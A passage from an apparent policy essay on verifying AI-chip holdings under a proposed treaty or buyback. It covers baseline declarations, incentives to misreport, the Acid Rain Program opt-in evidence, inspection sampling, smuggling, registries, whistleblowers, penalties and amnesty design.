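A treaty can instead take effect only once certain countries have joined, so that nobody gives up chips while a rival stays out. The danger is that a few holdouts can keep it from taking effect. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty requires 44 named countries to ratify, and because several have not, it is still not in force 30 years after it opened for signature. A chip treaty could name far fewer countries, because American and Chinese owners hold more than three-quarters of the world's capacity.

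## Declaring what each owner holds

To apply a 30% quota, an authority must know how many chips an owner holds, and it would usually have to get that number from the owner. A baseline declaration is an owner's or a country's statement of all the chips it holds at a fixed date, against which the authority measures surrenders. Without one, the authority can't tell whether 400 surrendered chips are 40% of a fleet or 4%. New Zealand's police had this problem with most of the guns in their buyback because they had a list of only the military-style ones.

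A declaration helps only if it is true. The example fleet has 950 H100-equivalents. If its owner leaves out the 200 B200s, it declares 490, and under a quota of 30% of capacity it has to surrender 147 instead of 285, or 15.5% of the true total. The owner hands in its 300 A100s and 57 of its H100s, worth about $2.1 million to it, instead of chips worth $4.1 million. The authority records full compliance, although the B200s, the owner's best chips and nearly half its capacity, are missing from the count and from any lottery for the chips to be surrendered.

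### Why owners would declare too little or too much

The rule that follows a declaration determines which way an owner would want to falsify it. The examples in this table use the example fleet.

| Rule | Owner gains by declaring | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Surrender 30% of declared capacity | Too little | Leaving out the B200s cuts the surrender from 285 H100-equivalents to 147 |
| Fit $1,000 of monitoring equipment to every declared chip | Too little | Leaving out the B200s saves $200,000 |
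| Keep no more than 70% of declared capacity | Too much | Declaring 1,357 H100-equivalents lets the owner keep all 950 |
| Receive $15,500 for each H100-equivalent by which holdings fall below the declaration | Too much | Listing the 100 dead chips as working B200s, then reporting them as scrapped, earns about $3.6 million |

Requiring owners to surrender 30% of the chips they declare rewards under-declaring, while limiting them to keeping 70% of what they declare rewards over-declaring. An authority could enforce both rules at once. An owner that declared 1,357 H100-equivalents would then have to surrender 407, and one that declared 490 could keep only 343.

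It is easier to catch an owner that declares too many chips than one that declares too few, because the authority can ask to see declared chips but has to find hidden ones.

Paying owners for each chip they hand in gives them no reason to misreport their holdings, unless the program adds a bonus for surrendering a whole fleet. Governments could have reasons to overstate some holdings and hide others. For example, a government that expected a treaty to let it keep a fixed share of its chips might exaggerate its civilian stock while leaving out a military cluster.

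### Choosing the date

Owners can also change what they hold before the baseline date. Suppose the authority announces in January that owners may keep 70% of whatever they have in July. The example fleet's owner buys about 1,360 A100s at $4,000 each, which raises its total to 1,357 H100-equivalents. In July it hands in those A100s and keeps its original fleet. If the authority pays $4,000 for each A100, the owner loses almost nothing, and the authority has spent $5.4 million on chips that the owner bought to surrender.

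Under a rule that takes 30% of declared chips, owners would want to hold fewer chips on the day of declaration. They could sell chips to an affiliate or ship them to a country outside the program, much as the Soviet Union moved weapons out of the area covered by the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe before signing it.

Asking owners to declare what they held on a date that has already passed prevents both. The Dutch car scrappage program used a past date in its ownership rule. For chips, the end of a recent financial quarter would be convenient, because large companies already prepare accounts for that date. The authority would also need records of later sales to know who was responsible for each chip.

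Even a baseline date in the past can't stop owners from preparing if they see a program coming. Public debate over a chip treaty would probably last months or years, and a company could guess roughly how the baseline would work. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments start tracking clusters above 1,000 H100-equivalents before the agreement they propose takes effect. On its first day, officials would go to the major data centers to make sure nobody removed chips.

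### Power plants with generous baselines

An honest declaration can still produce a bad baseline if the owner's holdings were going to fall anyway. The best evidence comes from the US Acid Rain Program, which required power plants to hold a tradable permit, called an allowance, for each ton of sulfur dioxide they emitted. From 1995 the program covered the 263 dirtiest large generating units. Most others didn't have to join until 2000, but a unit could opt in early if it shared an owner or operator with one of the 263. Units that opted in received free allowances based on their past emissions, and their owners could sell any they didn't need or use them at another plant.

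Montero (1999), in *Voluntary Compliance with Market-Based Environmental Policy*, examined which units volunteered. In the working-paper version, 620 units were eligible and 182 opted in. Their emissions had followed very different paths from those of the units that stayed out:

| Sulfur dioxide emissions (thousand tons) | 1985 | 1990 | 1993 | 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 182 units that opted in | 1,377 | 1,272 | 973 | 853 |
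| 438 eligible units that stayed out | 2,104 | 2,386 | 2,505 | 2,884 |

The volunteers' emissions had fallen by 29% between 1985 and 1993, before any application to join could have been approved. Their allowances reflected the higher emissions of the late 1980s. In 1995 they received allowances for 1,329 thousand tons and emitted 853 thousand. Montero estimates that they would have emitted about 1,079 thousand tons if they had stayed out, so joining cut their emissions by about 226 thousand tons. The other 250 thousand surplus allowances rewarded reductions that had already happened, and their owners could use them to cover extra pollution elsewhere.

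A generous baseline made a unit much more likely to join. In Montero's model, a coal-fired unit that was average in every respect had a 32% chance of opting in, while an otherwise average unit with an allowance surplus one standard deviation above average had an 84% chance. Units also joined because they could cut pollution cheaply, or because joining early spared them stricter limits on nitrogen oxides.

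These owners didn't need to lie. After environmental groups objected, the government had tightened the formula by basing allowances on the lowest of four past or permitted emission rates. But it hadn't foreseen that railroads would sharply cut the cost of shipping low-sulfur coal from Wyoming, which made many plants cleaner for reasons unrelated to the program.

Whether the opt-in did harm overall is less certain. Montero estimates that it saved about $49 million in pollution-control costs and caused about $51 million in damage from extra pollution. The 95% confidence interval for the $2 million net loss runs from a $25 million loss to a $21 million gain. Using the Environmental Protection Agency's much higher estimate of pollution damage, the loss could reach several hundred million dollars.

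A chip program that paid for reductions from a baseline would probably attract the same kind of volunteer. If the example fleet's owner already planned to scrap its 300 A100s, it would collect $1.4 million for them at $15,500 per H100-equivalent. A company that planned to double its fleet would stay out. World capacity has been growing fast, so the volunteers would mostly be the few companies that were shrinking. A sudden fall in rents, like the one in November, could have the same effect as cheap Wyoming coal, because many more owners would be ready to scrap old chips after the authority had fixed their baselines.

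The authority could set baselines lower, but that would also drive away owners who would have made real reductions. Montero describes the regulator's choice as a trade-off between cheaper reductions and fewer unneeded allowances. A compulsory program avoids this problem, since owners with strict baselines can't stay out, but the authority still has to find out whether owners' declarations are true.

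### Checking declarations against sales records

Chip makers know what they have sold, so an authority can compare their records with what owners declare. Scher and colleagues propose collecting several years of records from chip makers such as Nvidia, AMD and Huawei, from server companies such as Dell and Lenovo, and from distributors. For Google's TPUs, the authority would need Broadcom's shipment records instead.

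If the sales records and the declaration both list serial numbers, a computer can compare every entry. Sampling is useful when inspectors can see only some of the records, as Scher and colleagues suggest for foreign inspectors, or when they want to physically inspect the chips.

Suppose that a share f of the chips in an owner's sales records are undeclared, and an inspector picks n serial numbers at random. The chance that any one pick misses the undeclared chips is 1 − f, so:

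probability of finding at least one undeclared chip = 1 − (1 − f)^n

In the example fleet, 200 of the 1,000 chips are undeclared, so f is 20%. The chance that ten picks all miss them is 0.8^10, or about 0.11, and the inspector finds at least one with probability 0.89. Smaller omissions are much harder to find:

| Share of chips undeclared | Chance that 10 picks find one | Picks needed for a 95% chance |
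|---|---|---|
| 20% | 89% | 14 |
| 5% | 40% | 59 |
| 1% | 10% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 2,995 |

The danger from hidden chips depends more on their number than on their share of the fleet, which the formula uses. A hyperscaler with a million chips could hide 1,000 B200s by omitting only 0.1% of its fleet. Those chips would amount to 2,300 H100-equivalents, over 140 times the limit for unmonitored clusters in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty. Inspectors should therefore check more chips at large companies. At $200 each, the cost assumed earlier for testing a chip, 3,000 checks would cost $600,000, a small sum for an owner of that size.

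Inspectors should also sample each chip model separately. In the example fleet, an inspector who picks only from the B200s in the sales records is certain to find a missing one on the first pick. Owners have the most reason to hide their newest chips, so inspectors could sample those more heavily.

The formula assumes that the inspector, not the owner, chooses the serial numbers, that the sales records are complete, and that an owner can't pass off one chip as another. It also counts every missing chip as a false declaration, although an owner may have thrown a chip away and lost the paperwork. If 2% of an honest owner's chips were missing for this reason, ten picks would include at least one of them 18% of the time. A missing chip should therefore lead to more checks before any fine.

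#### Resold and smuggled chips

Sales records may identify only the first buyer. If that buyer resold its chips, it can truthfully leave them out of its declaration, and the last traceable owner may be a small reseller in another country. Avellar and Grunewald explain that Nvidia and server companies generally aren't liable under US export rules for what happens after a resale, unless they knew that the reseller intended to break those rules. Resellers, including foreign ones, are liable, but tracing the chips they sold may require access to company records abroad.

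A smuggled chip usually appears in the records under the name of a front company. If inspectors choose that chip to check, they can discover that the front company doesn't have it, but they won't learn from this who does. If they check only the current holder's purchases, they will never choose the chip, because the holder doesn't appear in the manufacturer's records.

An authority could hold each buyer responsible for its chips until the buyer proved who it had sold them to. This might be unfair to companies that had already sold old servers legally and never had to keep such proof, but it would give future sellers a reason to check their buyers.

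Sampling from every chip a manufacturer has sold, not just one owner's purchases, would at least show how large the problem is. If inspectors picked 10,000 chips from all sales and couldn't find 300, they could estimate that 3% were unaccounted for, give or take about a third of a percentage point. That would be considerably more precise than Scher and colleagues' estimate that smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. It could also give a better estimate of how many chips have no known owner.

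### Other ways to find undeclared chips

Chips in use leave other traces, such as electricity bills. On the power figures used earlier, the example fleet's working A100s and H100s draw about 760 kilowatts, and the 200 B200s would add 360. If the owner ran all these chips at one site, the site would use nearly 50% more electricity than the declaration implied.

Cloud companies also bill customers by the hour. The 400 declared H100s could supply at most about 3.5 million chip-hours a year, so an owner that billed for 5 million would have at least 171 more. Loan documents are useful because a borrower wants its lender to believe it has plenty of chips. An owner that listed 200 B200s as security for a loan would find it hard to explain why it had declared none. These checks work better for companies with customers and lenders than for someone who keeps 50 chips switched off in a warehouse.

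#### A registry

A chip registry would replace one-off declarations with a continuing record of who holds each chip. Avellar and Grunewald point out that US export records show how many chips companies have shipped, not how many remain at each site. Only data centers in one special licensing program have to keep inventory logs and report to the government twice a year. A registry could make a sale invalid until the buyer had registered the chip, but following chips abroad would require foreign governments to cooperate. The registry would also take years to build, as New Zealand's gun registry has.

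Some chips could report their own location. A server at a known place sends a message to a chip and times the reply, which can't travel faster than light. A quick, authenticated reply therefore shows that the chip is nearby. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of less than $1 million to develop the software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run a network of servers. The method works only for chips that are running and connected to a network, and a determined government could probably defeat it.

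#### Inspections

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) recommend tracking chips instead of searching for secret data centers, partly because several small sites may be able to train a model together. Owners would report their chips, and inspectors would count them and install cameras to check that the chips stayed in place. This could start immediately, although governments would have to let foreign inspectors into their data centers.

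Counting boxes isn't enough. The Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that the accused in this year's dummy-server case staged thousands of replicas and used them first on the manufacturer's own auditors. A co-founder of that manufacturer, Super Micro, pleaded not guilty, according to Bloomberg Law's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026).

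Inspecting only declared sites is also risky. Avellar and Grunewald note that the International Atomic Energy Agency relied heavily on routine visits to particular facilities in the 1980s, which contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program. The agency later began judging each country on a much wider range of information. A chip authority would need to do something similar, because an owner hiding 200 B200 chips won't keep them at the site it declares.

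#### People who know

Hiding chips requires technicians, drivers and managers, any of whom might talk. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) treat whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence as separate ways to check compliance, and consider the first two relatively simple to set up. They say it is unclear how well whistleblower programs work, because that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

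A hidden cluster is more likely to be reported if more people know about it. If ten people know and each has a 5% chance of reporting it in a given year, the sampling formula gives a 40% chance that at least one of them does, compared with 5% if only one person knows. These figures are rough because the formula assumes that people decide independently, which is doubtful for colleagues who share a boss or fear the same government. A reward of 10% of the value of 200 B200s would be $700,000, probably enough to persuade some technicians but not someone who feared prison for speaking to foreign inspectors.

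Most of these methods become less useful as clusters get smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that small facilities employ fewer people and leave fewer public traces. Scher and colleagues rate sales tracking as very useful to a government looking for clusters of 1,000 H100-equivalents or more in its own country, but unreliable for clusters of 100 or fewer. They rate payment programs as very useful for small clusters and no use for the largest. A voluntary buyback might therefore add most where other checks are weakest, if the owners of small clusters had some reason to sell.

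Scher and colleagues would also let governments buy broken chips at a reduced price, so that they could certify the chips' destruction and prevent anyone from repairing them for use in an unmonitored facility. Each purchase would remove a serial number from the inspectors' list.

### Penalties and amnesties

An owner that expects to get away with a false declaration has little reason to tell the truth. The example fleet's owner saves about $2.1 million under the quota by hiding its B200s. If it cares only about the average result, it will declare them when:

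probability of getting caught × penalty > savings from lying

If the chance of getting caught is 89%, as with ten random picks from complete sales records, a penalty of about $2.3 million is enough. If the chance is 10%, the penalty has to exceed $21 million, three times what the hidden chips are worth. Confiscating the $7 million worth of B200s would be enough on its own only if the chance were above about 30%.

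Large fines work poorly against small companies, which can go bankrupt, and foreign companies may be difficult to fine at all. Criminal charges against executives who sign false declarations would be harder to escape. An authority that can't impose a heavier penalty has to raise the chance of detection instead.

#### The economics of confession

An amnesty encourages people who have already broken the law to come forward. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, worked out how much leniency to offer. In their model, a violator can report and pay a reduced fine, r, or stay silent and face a probability p of an examination and, if it finds the violation, a larger fine, s. People report when r is no more than p × s. If the full fine is $20 million and the chance of an examination is 10%, an owner will report and pay any reduced fine up to $2 million.

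If the authority sets the reduced fine at exactly $2 million, breaking the law costs as much on average as it did without the offer, so people have no more reason to do it. The authority saves the cost of examining those who confess. Those who confess avoid the risk of a much bigger fine, which matters to people who dislike risk. A free amnesty also brings in confessions, but it lowers the expected fine for the original offense and may encourage further offenses.

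Kaplow and Shavell mention an independent 1993 analysis by Arun Malik. He found that a regulator that relies on self-reporting can inspect less often but has to penalize firms more often, because they confess to violations it would otherwise have missed. Self-reporting therefore saves the most when inspections are expensive compared with collecting fines, as they probably would be for chips scattered across thousands of sites.

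Kaplow and Shavell assume in their model that people who report need no examination. This fits chips imperfectly, because an owner might confess to 50 hidden B200s to draw attention away from another 150. Owners that use an amnesty should therefore still face random checks, with a heavier penalty for any chips they leave out.

In their model, people who confess also keep whatever they gained from breaking the law. A chip owner who confesses would usually lose the chip or have to put it under monitoring. If the program takes the chip and pays for it, the owner comes forward when:

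reduced fine + value of the chip − payment ≤ probability of getting caught × (full fine + value of the chip)

Suppose someone has a smuggled B200 that would sell for $50,000. They have a 10% chance of getting caught, in which case the authorities would seize the chip and fine them $100,000. Keeping the chip costs the holder $15,000 on average, so even with no fine for confessing, the holder won't surrender it for less than $35,000. If the chance of getting caught were one in three, the expected loss would be $50,000, and the holder would surrender the chip for nothing. The program could spend its money on either payments or enforcement, and better enforcement would also deter people from buying smuggled chips.

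A combined amnesty and buyback could attract new smuggling if it accepted chips acquired after the announcement. If it paid $35,000 for any B200, a thief could sell it stolen ones. Manufacturers' records would let the authority reject chips first sold after the cut-off date, but it would also have to check whether chips had been reported stolen, as Seattle's police did for guns.

Owners who expect a second amnesty, or an extension like Canada's, may wait to see whether enforcement ever starts. To discourage waiting, the authority could waive fines for owners who confess in the first three months, then charge a reduced fine that rises every month until the amnesty ends. Inspections would have to start during those three months, because owners who see no inspectors will probably assume they have almost no chance of getting caught.
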